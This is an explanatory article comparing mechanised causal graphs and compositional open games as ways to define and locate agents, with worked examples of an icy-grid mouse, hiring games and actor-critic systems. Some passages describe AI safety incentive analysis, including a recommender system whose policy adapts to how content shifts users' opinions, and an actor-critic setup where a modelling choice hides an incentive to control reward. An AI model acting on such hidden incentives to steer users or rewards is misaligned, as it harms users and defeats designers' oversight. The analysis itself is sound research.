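# What counts as an agent: mechanised causal graphs compared with compositional game theory

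## What do the two frameworks model, and why does the location of an agent matter?

An agent, in artificial intelligence and in economics, is roughly a system that acts to bring something about. Mechanised causal graphs and compositional game theory are two mathematical frameworks for describing systems that contain agents. In mechanised causal graphs, researchers in causal modelling draw a system's variables with arrows showing how they depend on each other, then add a second layer of variables that determine how those dependences work. Compositional game theory comes from category theory, the branch of mathematics concerned with how processes fit together, and its practitioners build a game out of smaller pieces, some of which are players. The two frameworks cover much of the same subject matter but differ on what makes a piece of a system an agent.

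The location of an agent matters in practice because a trained AI system has many parts. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. In one common design, the actor-critic, a critic estimates how much reward each available action will bring, and an actor uses those estimates to pick an action. A training loop adjusts both, and human designers choose the reward and the loop. Any of these, or the whole system, could be what pursues a goal.

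*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses a one-step example with an actor and a critic to show how much the location of an agent can matter. The critic outputs a list *Q* with one predicted reward for each possible action. The actor's action *A* changes the state *S* of the world, and the state determines the reward *R*. The actor's score is *Q*(*A*), the critic's prediction for the action taken. The critic's score is −(*R* − *Q*(*A*))², which is highest when the prediction and reward are equal.

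In 2019 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano pointed out privately that it seemed reasonable to draw this system with the critic as its only agent and the actor as machinery. In that drawing, neither the state nor the reward lies on a causal path from the critic's output to the critic's score, so a standard incentive analysis implies that the system is not trying to influence either of them. Kenton and colleagues reject this conclusion because the actor and critic together clearly steer both. If the modeller draws two agents, the single-agent analysis no longer applies. If the modeller merges the actor and critic into one coarse agent, the same analysis shows the expected incentive to control the state and reward. The conclusion about safety therefore depends on where the modeller places the agents, even though the program is the same in all three drawings.

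A much smaller example, also from Kenton and colleagues, is useful for comparing the frameworks. A mouse stands in the middle of three squares in a row and goes left or right. The floor is covered in ice, so the mouse ends up in the square it chose with probability *p* = 0.75 and otherwise slips into the opposite one. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability *q* = 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. Let *D* be the mouse's decision, *X* the square where it ends up, and *U* its payoff, which is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 otherwise. Almost everyone would call the mouse the agent rather than the ice, so a definition of agency should give that answer, and on grounds that can be stated.

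### Policies, utilities and equilibrium

Game theory studies decision-makers (players, or agents) whose choices affect one another. A *decision rule* maps what a decision-maker observes to what it does, and an agent's *policy* is the collection of its decision rules. Game theorists more often call a policy a "strategy". The mouse observes nothing before it moves, so its decision rule is a choice of left or right, or a probability for each.

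A *utility* is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player. Where chance plays a part, as it does with the ice and the cheese, players compare policies by expected utility, the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities. A *best response* is a policy that does at least as well in expected utility as any other policy open to that player, given what everybody else is doing. The mouse has no rivals, so for it a best response is just an optimal policy. With several players, a set of policies is a *Nash equilibrium* when each is a best response to the rest. Write EUᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) for the expected utility of player *i* when *i* follows policy πᵢ and the others follow π₋ᵢ. The condition is then

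EUᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≥ EUᵢ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) for every player *i* and every alternative policy π′ᵢ.

In other words, no player can gain by changing policy alone. The prisoner's dilemma shows why the word "alone" matters. *Compositional Game Theory* (Ghani, Hedges and colleagues, 2016) gives it the following payoffs.

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
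| First player defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns a player 3 instead of 2 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Defecting is therefore the best response to either move, and mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, though both players would prefer mutual cooperation. Ghani and colleagues note that the two would cooperate if they acted as a single agent. The predicted behaviour therefore changes from defection to cooperation when a modeller treats the pair as one agent instead of two, even though the moves and payoffs stay the same.

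### Causal models and game graphs

A *structural causal model* is a set of variables, each computed from its causes and random noise. In the mouse's world, the noise term for *X* is "grip" with probability 3/4 and "slip" otherwise. *X* equals *D* if the noise is "grip" and the opposite of *D* if it is "slip". The model's causal graph has an arrow from one variable to another whenever the function for the second depends on the first, so the graph here is *D* → *X* → *U*.

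Unlike a table of correlations, a causal model supports interventions. A *hard intervention* replaces a variable's function with a fixed value. For example, lifting the mouse into the right-hand square is a hard intervention, usually written do(*X* = right). A *soft intervention* replaces the function with a different one, as when somebody grits the ice and *p* rises to 0.95. Intervening differs from observing because finding the mouse in the right-hand square gives some evidence about which way it tried to go, while putting it there gives none.

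*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) follows the computer scientist Judea Pearl in ranking causal questions by how much a modeller must assume to answer them. Predictions from observation require the fewest assumptions, the effects of interventions require more, and counterfactuals require the most. For example, to work out whether a mouse that slipped this morning would have found the cheese on dry ground, the modeller has to know the underlying functions and infer the noise from the evidence.

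An *influence diagram* adds decisions and utilities to the graph so that it can represent choice. The version with several agents is called a *multi-agent influence diagram*, or *game graph*. Chance nodes are round, decision nodes are square and utility nodes are diamond-shaped, and colours show which agent owns which decisions and utilities. Chance and utility nodes come with probability distributions, but decision nodes don't, because the agent who owns each one will supply a decision rule. Arrows into a decision node, dotted by convention, show what information is available when the agent chooses. For the mouse, the game graph is a square *D*, a circle *X* and a diamond *U* in a row, with no arrows into *D*.

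The notation is more useful when there are two agents. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021) gives a hiring example in which a worker, who is either hard-working or lazy, decides whether to go to university, and a company's algorithm then decides whether to hire. The worker's temperament is a chance node with a dotted arrow to the worker's decision. It has no arrow to the algorithm's decision, because the algorithm observes only whether the worker has a degree. There is also no direct arrow from the worker's decision to the company's utility, because the company cares about temperament and not about education as such. The game graph shows both facts through the missing arrows and needs only one node for the algorithm's choice, whereas a traditional game tree needs four and leaves the reader to work out the same facts from the layout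 and payoffs.

Once every agent has picked its decision rules, the game graph turns back into an ordinary causal model, and anyone can compute the expected utilities from it. But when agents are present, the timing of an intervention matters. If somebody grits the ice before the mouse chooses a decision rule, and the mouse knows, it may choose a different rule. If the gritting happens afterwards, the mouse follows its old rule on the gritted ice. Hammond and colleagues (2023) call these pre-policy and post-policy interventions, and the causal test for agency depends on pre-policy interventions.

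A game graph by itself contains no such test. Whoever draws a square around *D* has already decided that *D* is a decision.

### Boxes and wires

Compositional game theorists draw *string diagrams*, in which boxes are processes and wires carry whatever passes between them, whereas the nodes of an influence diagram are variables and its arrows are dependences. Two boxes can join end to end, so the output of one becomes the input of the next, or sit side by side. In games, these arrangements roughly correspond to moving in sequence and moving at the same time.

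In *Compositionality and String Diagrams for Game Theory*, an introduction for economists, Hedges, Shprits and colleagues (2016) stress that a string diagram is literally an algebraic expression in an unfamiliar notation. They class game trees and influence diagrams as graphical representations of some underlying mathematics, and say that one cannot calculate with them in the same way. With a string diagram, a modeller can work out the meaning of a large diagram mechanically from the meanings of its parts, and can move the boxes without changing the result as long as the connections stay the same.

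In diagrams of games, some wires carry observations and moves forwards, and others carry payoffs back to the players, who must reason about them in advance. The mouse is a box with a forward wire going out for its move and a backward wire coming in for its payoff. The move passes through a box for the ice to a box that works out the payoff from the position of the cheese, and a wire carries that payoff back to the mouse.

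All these boxes are *open games*, which are pieces of a game with input and output ports. An open game can be a player, a utility function, or an aggregate of players and functions. Hedges and colleagues consider this uniformity a strength, since one can use a component while knowing only what its wires carry. But it also makes agents harder to locate, because one cannot tell from the wires going in and out of a box whether there is a player inside.

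### What each framework was for

Influence diagrams started as a tool for modelling a single decision-maker. Koller and Milch (2003) extended them to several in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, largely for computational reasons. To optimise one decision rule, an agent may need to consider only some of the other decision rules in the game, and Koller and Milch found a way to identify these from the diagram. One can then break a large game into smaller ones and solve them in turn, which can greatly reduce the computation needed to find Nash equilibria.

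Interest in AI safety came later, when Tom Everitt and others gave the arrows a causal reading and used the diagrams to analyse what a given design would lead an AI system to control. The Alignment Forum user zac_kenton, first author of *Discovering Agents*, described the goal as a unified theory of how design decisions create incentives, which could reveal risks before anyone trains the agent. In 2023, Hammond and colleagues introduced causal games, which combine this work with the version for several agents. One can use a causal game to check, for instance, whether forcing a variable to some value would raise a particular agent's payoff in every Nash equilibrium.

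All such analysis depends on having the right diagram, and Kenton and colleagues complained that modellers often assumed one without much justification. They defined an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently, and used this definition to derive a procedure for checking the diagram against experiments. Most of this work is still theoretical. In *Graphical Models for Decision-Making*, a review of work that combines causality and game theory, Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova (2025) found that practical applications were still limited.

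Open games grew out of economics and were modelled on software engineering. Hedges and colleagues observe that within a few years a junior programmer can be working with a hundred others on a product of tens of millions of lines of code, because each can use the others' components without knowing how they work inside. Economists had nothing comparable for games. Ghani and colleagues wanted to assemble economic models too large for the standard tools. This is hard because the behaviour of the whole need not follow in any simple way from the behaviour of the parts, as the prisoner's dilemma shows.

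Part of Ghani and colleagues' solution came from earlier work on *selection functions*. A selection function takes a valuation of the options and returns the acceptable ones. In the standard case, it picks the maximum. The valuation can summarise everything outside a component, including what other players will do, by giving the payoff of each possible move. Ghani and colleagues combined this idea with a treatment of games as processes to create the open game, which circulated from 2016 and appeared in print in 2018.

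Open games originally had no explicit notion of player. In *Translating Extensive Form Games to Open Games with Agency*, Capucci, Ghani and colleagues (2021) identified this as a weakness that made open games hard to relate to the rest of game theory. They introduced *open games with agency* to add players, which they needed to translate ordinary game trees into open games with the same equilibria. They were not trying to find agents in an unfamiliar system.

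The approach has since spread beyond economics. *Towards Foundations of Categorical Cybernetics* (Capucci, Gavranović and colleagues, 2021) generalised it to any process that interacts with both an environment and a controller, where the controller may be a group of game players or an algorithm that trains a neural network. *Reinforcement Learning in Categorical Cybernetics* (2024) applies the same mathematics to reinforcement learning, so both frameworks can now describe the kind of system in which the difficulty over actors and critics first arose.

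The two groups of researchers differ, however, on whether experimenters discover the agents in those descriptions or modellers put them there. Kenton and colleagues offer an experimental process that can, in principle and under some assumptions, establish whether something is an agent. In a footnote to the cybernetics paper, Capucci and colleagues remark that agency belongs to the model somebody makes of a system, rather than to the system itself.

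## How does a mechanised causal graph pick out an agent?

A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. Kenton and colleagues base their definition of an agent on this kind of adaptation. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that an agent acts for reasons, meaning that it chooses an action because it expects the action to lead to something it wants. Such a system would act differently if it knew that the action led to a different outcome.

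This is a claim about what would happen under an intervention, so it should be testable with a causal model, but the ordinary causal model of the mouse is not enough. The mouse's decision rule, the slipperiness of the ice and the usual place of the cheese are built into the functions for its move *D*, its position *X* and its payoff *U*, and an ordinary causal graph has no arrows between functions.

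### Mechanism variables

A *mechanised structural causal model* turns the functions into variables. Each ordinary variable *V*, now called an *object-level* variable, gets exactly one *mechanism variable* *Ṽ*, which determines how *V* depends on its object-level parents. In the mouse's world, *X̃* is the probability *p* that the mouse keeps its grip, *Ũ* is the probability *q* that the cheese is on the right, and *D̃* is the mouse's decision rule.

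The *mechanised causal graph* of this model has six nodes and three sorts of arrow. The object-level arrows *D* → *X* → *U* are the same as before. An arrow also runs from each mechanism to the variable it governs, and arrows can run between mechanisms. An arrow *Ũ* → *D̃* means that a change in the cheese's usual location causes a change in the mouse's rule.

Statisticians had used variables for parameters before Kenton and colleagues did. Philip Dawid drew such variables in 2002 and acknowledged that they could be linked, but did not study the links. Kenton and colleagues use these links to identify agents.

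Mechanism arrows can form a loop, which is not allowed for object-level arrows. In the hiring example, the worker's best rule depends on how the algorithm treats graduates, and the algorithm's best rule depends on which workers become graduates. Such a loop can have one solution, several or none, and the solutions correspond to equilibria of the game. If half of all workers are hard-working, the hiring game has three kinds of Nash equilibrium, in which the worker's expected payoff is 5, 4 and 3.5 respectively.

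Hammond and colleagues, who introduced mechanised games, deal with this by giving each decision a *rationality relation*. For any setting of the other mechanisms, the relation returns the set of decision rules the agent might choose, such as its best responses. A causal question then also has a set of answers, one for each equilibrium. Kenton and colleagues make the simpler assumption that the equations have exactly one solution under every intervention.

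### Interventions that an agent can adapt to

An object-level intervention changes a variable's value without changing its mechanism. A mechanism intervention changes how the variable's value is determined, and any decision rule that depends on that mechanism can change in response. In a game, these are the post-policy and pre-policy interventions, respectively.

The same intervention can have different results in the two cases. In the hiring example, a job adds 5 to a worker's payoff, and going to university subtracts 1 if the worker is hard-working and 2 if the worker is lazy. Suppose half of all workers are hard-working. In one equilibrium, everybody goes to university and the algorithm hires only graduates. Now suppose a lottery instead sends a random half of the workers to university. If the algorithm's rule stays the same, the workers who lose the lottery don't get jobs, and the expected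 payoff is ½ × (5 − 1.5) = 1.75. But if the firm knows about the lottery before it settles on a rule, it can no longer infer a worker's temperament from a degree. Its best rule is then to hire everybody, and the worker's expected payoff is 4.25.

Hammond and colleagues point out that pre-policy and post-policy interventions differ in what the agents know when they choose their rules, although the terms suggest a difference in the order of events. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends this to cases in which each agent knows about some interventions and not others.

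Unlike a firm facing a lottery, a mouse cannot be told that *p* has changed, so Kenton and colleagues suggest thinking of the mechanised model as a summary of repeated play. An experimenter repeatedly puts the mouse into the same three squares, and the mouse can learn from earlier episodes but not from the current one. To intervene on a mechanism, the experimenter makes the same change in every episode so that the mouse can learn about it. To measure the mouse's decision rule, the experimenter watches many episodes (strictly, infinitely many) after its behaviour has settled. An object-level intervention changes a single episode after that point, so the mouse cannot adapt to it.

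An appendix to *Discovering Agents* derives the arrows between mechanisms from repeated play. Its example is a bandit algorithm, a simple learning program that repeatedly chooses one of several options and receives a reward. Kenton and colleagues draw two rounds. The policy in round two depends on the choice and reward in round one, and that reward depends on the reward mechanism, so a path runs from the reward mechanism through the first reward to the second policy. Leaving the first choice and first reward out of the graph reduces this path to a direct arrow. Merging the two copies of each mechanism then gives a mechanised causal graph with an arrow from the reward mechanism to the policy.

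So an arrow between mechanisms can stand for a learning process that the graph does not show in detail. Commenting on Kenton and colleagues' Alignment Forum summary of the paper, co-author Tom Everitt said they should perhaps have given this derivation more prominence, because it shows how a repeated game leads to a natural division between object-level and mechanism variables. Because the arrow can stand for learning, the experiment tests the mouse together with its learning, which will matter for thermostats and for policies that stop changing after training.

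### Terminal edges

An arrow into the mouse's decision rule shows that the mouse adapts to something, but not whether it values that thing or only uses it to get something else. Also, not every mechanism that responds to another belongs to an agent. Kenton and colleagues address both problems by cutting variables off from their effects and checking whether the mechanism still responds.

They make the cut with a *structural mechanism intervention*. This is a setting *ṽ* of the mechanism of *V* under which *V* no longer depends on its object-level parents:

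Pr(*V* | parents of *V*, do(*Ṽ* = *ṽ*)) = Pr(*V* | do(*Ṽ* = *ṽ*)).

*V* can still be random, as long as its parents make no difference to it. An experimenter cuts a variable off from everything downstream by intervening in this way on all of its children, the variables its arrows point to. Since these are mechanism interventions, any agent in the system can take the cut into account.

An arrow *W̃* → *Ṽ* between mechanisms is a *terminal edge* if both of the following hold:

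- *Ṽ* still responds to *W̃* under at least one set of structural mechanism interventions that cuts *W* off from its children.
- *Ṽ* does not respond to *W̃* under any set of structural mechanism interventions that cuts *V* off from its children.

Cutting *W* off from everything downstream prevents an agent from using *W* as a means to something else. If the agent still changes its policy when *W* starts to work differently, it must value *W* for its own sake.

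Cutting off *V* tests whether *V* responds because of what it can bring about. Suppose a system recommends content and is scored by the number of clicks that a model of the user predicts. If engineers fit the model to past clicks, then a change in how people react to content will change the model's predictions, so there is an arrow into the mechanism for predicted clicks. But that mechanism responds because engineers fitted it to data, and it would respond even if the predicted clicks affected nothing, so the arrow is not terminal.

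Formally, a decision is a variable whose mechanism has an incoming terminal edge, and a utility is a variable whose mechanism has an outgoing one.

### From experiments to a game graph

Two algorithms apply the definition. Algorithm 1 takes the results of interventions on all the variables and produces a mechanised causal graph with its terminal edges marked.

1. Take any two variables *W* and *V*, whether object-level or mechanism, and use interventions to hold every other variable at a fixed value.
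2. Change *W* by intervention. If the distribution of *V* changes, draw an arrow from *W* to *V*. Try every combination of fixed values before concluding that there is no arrow. Repeat for every ordered pair.
3. Check that the result is a mechanised causal graph. Each object-level variable must have exactly one mechanism pointing to it, and no arrow may run from an object-level variable to a mechanism. If the check fails, stop and report an error.
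4. For each arrow *W̃* → *Ṽ* between mechanisms, hold the other mechanisms at settings that cut *W* off from its children and vary *W̃*. If *Ṽ* responds under any such settings, mark the arrow as terminal.
5. Now hold the other mechanisms at settings that cut *V* off from its children and vary *W̃* again. If *Ṽ* responds under any such settings, remove the mark.

Kenton and colleagues call the procedure in the first two steps *leave-one-out* causal discovery because it intervenes on every variable except the one whose response is being tested. It can handle loops between mechanisms because only one variable can respond at a time.

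The procedure also finds only direct influence, as the actor-critic example shows. Suppose the actor's actions begin to affect the state of the world differently. In normal operation, the critic would learn to make different predictions, and the actor would then change its behaviour. But when the experimenter holds the critic's rule fixed, the actor's best rule stays the same, because the actor's score depends only on the critic's predictions. The procedure therefore draws an arrow from the state's mechanism to the critic's rule but not to the actor's. Each rule still has an incoming terminal edge from the mechanism for its own score, so the procedure finds two decisions where Christiano's drawing had one.

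Algorithm 2 requires no further experiments. For every terminal edge *W̃* → *Ṽ*, it labels *V* as a decision and *W* as a utility. It labels all other variables as chance. It then removes the mechanisms and keeps the object-level arrows. It assigns decisions and utilities to agents by giving the same colour to those that terminal edges connect. The output is a game graph.

On the Alignment Forum, Zachary Kenton roughly estimated that the method's running time grows with the square of the number of variables. The number of pairs of variables does grow that way, but each pair may need many experiments. With twenty variables, there are eighteen others to hold fixed for each pair, and even if each had only two possible values, there would be 2¹⁸, or about 260,000, combinations. Kenton and colleagues note that more efficient methods of causal discovery exist but require extra assumptions. Everitt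 thought that the work's main value was conceptual and that it hardly mattered whether practical algorithms exist.

### The mouse, worked through

If the mouse tries to go right, it finds the cheese either by keeping its grip when the cheese is on the right or by slipping when the cheese is on the left. The probability is

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

If the mouse tries to go left, it gets the cheese with probability 0.30, so its best rule is to go right. The experimenter then moves the cheese so that *q* = 0.1 and lets the mouse learn of the change. Going right now succeeds with probability 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30 and going left with probability 0.70, so its best rule becomes to go left.

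In general, the mouse's chance of success is (2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1) higher if it goes right than if it goes left. It should therefore go right if *p* and *q* are both above or both below one half, and left if one is above and the other below. Some interventions on the ice don't reveal that the mouse's rule depends on it. Gritting the ice so that *p* rises to 0.95 improves the mouse's chances from 0.70 to 0.86, but the mouse was already going right and still does. An experimenter who only gritted the ice would conclude that the mouse's rule did not depend on the ice. To see the dependence, the experimenter has to make the ice so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the opposite side from the one it chose.

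The table lists the experiments that matter for the mouse's decision rule, assuming that the mouse goes right when both directions are equally good.

| What the experimenter sets | Chance of cheese going right | Chance of cheese going left | Mouse's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.75, *q* = 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| *p* = 0.75, *q* = 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| *p* = 0.25, *q* = 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
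| Mouse always ends up on the right, *q* = 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | right (tie) |
| Mouse always ends up on the right, *q* = 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | right (tie) |
| Coin toss decides whether mouse gets cheese, *p* = 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | right (tie) |
| Coin toss decides whether mouse gets cheese, *p* = 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | right (tie) |

The top three rows show that the mouse's rule depends on both the cheese mechanism and the slipping mechanism, so Algorithm 1 draws the arrows *Ũ* → *D̃* and *X̃* → *D̃*. It draws no arrows in the other direction, because changing the mouse's rule does not make the ice more slippery.

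The arrow from the cheese mechanism is terminal because the mouse's rule still responds to *q* when *U* is cut off from its children. *U* has no children, so the cut changes nothing. To cut *D* off from its only child, *X*, the experimenter makes the mouse end up in the right-hand square whatever it tries to do. Moving the cheese still changes the probability that the mouse gets it from 0.90 to 0.10, but the mouse's choice no longer affects that probability, so the mouse has no reason to change its rule.

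The arrow from the slipping mechanism fails the test. The only child of *X* is *U*, and the experimenter can cut the link between them by tossing a coin to decide whether the mouse gets cheese, wherever it is. Changing *p* then doesn't affect the mouse's chances of getting cheese, so its rule stays the same. The mouse had adapted to the ice only because its position affected those chances.

From the one terminal edge, Algorithm 2 labels *D* as a decision, *U* as a utility and *X* as chance. This recovers the game graph in which a modeller had simply drawn a square around *D*. The procedure did not use the fact that *D* was the mouse's move. But the experimenter had to choose the three variables and know how to intervene on their mechanisms, and critics of the definition have focused on those choices.

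### When is the answer correct?

The procedure will find a real decision under fairly modest conditions. The model must include either the agent's utility or a variable on the path from the decision to the utility, and that variable must matter enough to the agent to shape its behaviour. Experimenters must also intervene on mechanisms in ways that change the agent's best policy, and let the agent respond. Even under these conditions, the procedure can label something a decision when it is not one. Kenton and colleagues make five stronger assumptions to guarantee a fully correct game graph.

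1. Each agent's decisions and utilities form a connected group of their own. To check this, link each decision to those of its owner's utilities that it can affect without going through another of them. Each connected group must contain exactly one agent's decisions and utilities, with at least one of each.
2. Whatever the mechanism interventions, every agent chooses a best response in every situation where it might have to decide.
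3. Each agent ranks its decision rules in a fixed order, and when several are equally good it picks the one that comes first.
4. Only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal edges.
5. Experimenters can set the mechanism of any variable to any deterministic function of its parents, and the agents will know about it.

By Theorem 1, running Algorithm 1 and then Algorithm 2 on any mechanised game that satisfies all five produces the game's true graph, with the correct arrows, decisions, utilities and division into agents.

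The proof that the procedure finds every decision generalises the experiment with the mouse. Assumption 1 gives a decision *D* a path to one of its owner's utilities, *U*. Assumption 5 lets an experimenter make each variable on the path copy the one before it, so that *U* is 1 if *D* is 1 and 0 if *D* is 0, and stop all other variables from depending on *D*. A best-responding agent then chooses 1, and switches to 0 when the experimenter inverts the function for *U*. The switch still occurs if *U* is cut off from its children, so Algorithm 1 marks *Ũ* → *D̃* as terminal. If *D* is cut off from its own children, all decision rules have the same expected utility. The agent then uses whichever comes first in its order of preference, regardless of the function for *U*, so the mark stays.

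The proof also has to show that only utilities are labelled as utilities. Suppose *W* is not a utility, and the experimenter cuts it off from its children and holds every other mechanism fixed except the decision rule under test. A change in the mechanism of *W* can then affect only *W* itself, so it makes no difference to anybody's expected utility. An agent that always optimises, and always breaks ties in the same way, has no reason to change its rule, so there is no terminal edge out of *W̃*. To find the arrows that show what an agent can observe, the experimenter can impose a decision rule that uses all the available information, which makes each of them appear as an ordinary causal arrow.

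The remaining claim is that Algorithm 2 never labels something as a decision when it isn't one. The proof relies on Assumption 4, which says that only decisions have incoming terminal edges. Algorithm 2 identifies decisions by those same edges, so the assumption already rules out false positives. The theorem therefore gives no independent reason to believe that everything with an incoming terminal edge is an agent. Anyone who doubts that these edges always indicate an agent has to argue about the definition itself, using examples.

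Exact optimisation is a strong requirement, and it matters in two ways. The more obvious is that a careless agent may fail to respond. If *q* falls to 0.45, going left becomes better than going right by 0.05. A perfect optimiser will switch, but a mouse that ignores differences smaller than 0.1 will not. This is not too serious with the full range of interventions in Assumption 5, because the experimenter can always widen the difference until one choice is certain to succeed and the other is certain to fail.

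The other problem is that an imperfect agent may respond when it has no reason to. A mouse might habitually go left on very slippery ice, even when a coin toss decides whether it gets any cheese. Its rule then still responds to the slipping mechanism after the experimenter cuts the link between position and cheese. Unless the habit also shows up when the mouse's choice has no effect on its position, Algorithm 1 will mark the arrow from the slipping mechanism to the rule as terminal, and Algorithm 2 will classify position as something the mouse values for its own sake. Hammond and colleagues' rationality relations can describe agents that settle for nearly optimal policies, but Theorem 1 does not cover them.

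Fixed tie-breaking is necessary because cutting a decision off from its effects always creates a tie. In the table, the mouse that always ends up on the right is indifferent between its two moves at either value of *q*. Suppose it happened to go right when *q* = 0.9 and left when *q* = 0.1. Algorithm 1 would treat this as a response to the cheese, remove the mark from *Ũ* → *D̃*, and so miss the only decision in the system. A real mouse could easily behave like this, since the move it settles on may depend on which one it tried first.

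The requirement to choose well in *every* situation has a similar purpose. An ordinary best response allows any behaviour in situations that never arise. If all workers are hard-working, for example, the worker's decision rule can have a lazy worker do anything. The proportion of hard-working people therefore affects which decision rules count as best responses, even though it shouldn't affect what a worker who knows their own temperament does. Game theorists rule this out with *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, which requires good play in every self-contained part of a game, and Kenton and colleagues adopt it in Assumption 2.

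Kenton and colleagues regard Assumption 1 as the most restrictive of the five. For example, it excludes two agents that share a utility, and an agent whose decision does not affect its own utility. Assumption 2 looks at least as restrictive for trained AI systems, which seldom optimise anything exactly.

Assumption 5 also limits what can be a node in the graph, because experimenters must be able to change each mechanism separately. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) gives the example of two agents, one who wants as many bicycles in the world as possible and one who wants as few as possible. If each agent has a utility node, the two nodes are connected logically rather than causally, and no experiment could change one without changing the other. The paper therefore treats a utility as a function of the variables in the graph, rather than as a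 node.

### Systems without agents, and independent mechanisms

Some systems contain no agents, and the procedure should be able to show this. Kenton and colleagues consider a chain in which *X* causes *Y* and *Y* causes *Z*, as altitude affects temperature and temperature affects snow cover. Changing how one variable works does not change how the others work. Algorithm 1 therefore finds no arrows between mechanisms, Algorithm 2 finds no decisions or utilities, and the output is an ordinary causal graph. This result can be wrong if the interventions are inadequate. For example, an experimenter who moved the cheese but never gave the mouse time to learn about it would also find no agent.

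The chain satisfies the principle of *independent causal mechanisms*, under which changing one mechanism does not change any other, and knowing one gives no information about any other. The standard example also uses altitude and temperature. Some countries are more mountainous than others, but the physical relationship between altitude and temperature is the same everywhere. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, treat the principle as key to estimating causal relations from data. They also expect that a system whose model of the world consists of independent modules would need to adjust only a few of them for a new task.

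Agents violate both parts of the principle of independent mechanisms. When the experimenter moves the cheese, the mouse's decision rule changes too. And someone who sees the mouse settle on going right, and knows that it usually keeps its grip, can infer that the cheese is not usually on the left. Hammond and colleagues had already observed that games break the assumption of independence. Building on this, Kenton and colleagues say the principle fails for any agent's decision rule and for any mechanism relevant to one. They expect it to fail for sociological data and for data that reinforcement learning agents generate during training. They also hope that researchers can use Algorithm 1 to find the arrows that violate the principle, and so learn which systems the principle can safely be applied to.

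Mechanisms that do not belong to decisions can also depend on one another, and a safety analysis that overlooks this can be wrong. Everitt and others had suggested scoring a recommendation system on predicted clicks instead of real ones, to remove any incentive to change users' opinions. The game graph appeared to confirm that the system had no such incentive. But if engineers fit the user model to past clicks, the way content changes people's opinions affects the predictions, which in turn affect the system's policy. The mechanised causal graph has a path through all three mechanisms, so the policy does adapt to the way content changes users' opinions.

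The game graph cannot show this path, because Algorithm 2 discards all the mechanisms and any non-terminal arrows between them. Algorithm 3 reconstructs a mechanised causal graph from a game graph, but it cannot recover an arrow into the mechanism of a non-decision variable. Kenton and colleagues conclude that an incentive analysis based on a game graph is reliable only if no such arrows exist.

Jørgensen and colleagues connect independence and agency more directly. They call a mechanism an agent, relative to a given utility function and standard of rationality, if it always responds rationally to that utility. By this definition alone, anything can count as an agent, even the ice, because every policy is a best response when the utility function is constant. They therefore call an agent *non-trivial* only if its behaviour differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. A mechanism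 that stays the same whatever happens to the others cannot meet this condition. They also prove that, under certain conditions on how a simplified model represents a detailed one, a variable in the simplified model cannot be a non-trivial agent if all the mechanisms it stands for are independent.

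## What is a player in an open game?

To model the mouse with open games, a modeller takes a ready-made component that represents a choice, connects it to components for the ice and the cheese, and calculates what the mouse will do. The mouse is a player because the modeller used that component for it, so they don't need an experiment to find the agent. The significance of being a player therefore depends on how components that choose differ from those that don't, and the original definition of an open game distinguishes them very little.

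### Four ports and four parts

An open game has four ports. Observations from a set *X* come in on one side, and moves from a set *Y* go out on the other. In the backward direction, a utility from a set *R* comes in where the moves went out, and a value from a set *S*, the *coutility*, goes out where the observations came in. Ghani and colleagues write such a game as 𝒢 : (*X*, *S*) → (*Y*, *R*) and define it by four parts:

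- a set Σ of *strategy profiles*, where a profile normally contains one strategy for each decision inside the game
- a *play function* P : Σ × *X* → *Y*, which gives the move that follows from a profile and an observation
- a *coplay function* C : Σ × *X* × *R* → *S*, which gives the coutility that follows from a profile, an observation and a utility
- a *best-response function* B, which takes a context and returns a relation between strategy profiles.

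A context is a pair (*x*, *k*). The state *x* is an observation of what has happened so far. The continuation *k* : *Y* → *R* gives the payoff that each possible move would bring, including moves that nobody makes. The relation B(*x*, *k*) holds between profiles σ and σ′ when σ′ is a best response to σ in that context. A profile is an equilibrium if it is a best response to itself.

The word "continuation" comes from programming, where it means what the rest of a program will do with a computed value. Hedges and colleagues consider continuations the key to the whole approach. In an open game, a continuation is the valuation that a selection function takes as input, and it represents everything outside the component.

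Coutility, the least familiar part, is what a component returns to whatever came before it. Ghani and colleagues illustrate it with someone who gives money to a friend who knows about champagne. The friend orders a bottle from a shop and hands it over. If the friend is an open game, the money is the observation and the order is the move. The bottle is the friend's utility when it arrives from the shop. When the friend hands it over, it is the friend's coutility and becomes the first person's utility. Coutility need not be a number. In this example, *S* could be a set of types of wine.

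### Components that choose and components that compute

The basic component with a player in it is a *decision*. It has type (*X*, 1) → (*Y*, ℝ), where ℝ is the set of real numbers and 1 is a set with a single element, which amounts to an unused port. A strategy is any function from observations to moves, and the play function applies it. The coplay function returns nothing of interest. In a context (*x*, *k*), a strategy σ′ is a best response exactly when

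*k*(σ′(*x*)) ≥ *k*(*y*) for every move *y* in *Y*.

In other words, the move that σ′ prescribes for the observation *x* must maximise the continuation. The current strategy σ does not appear in the condition because a decision has only one player, who has nobody else to respond to.

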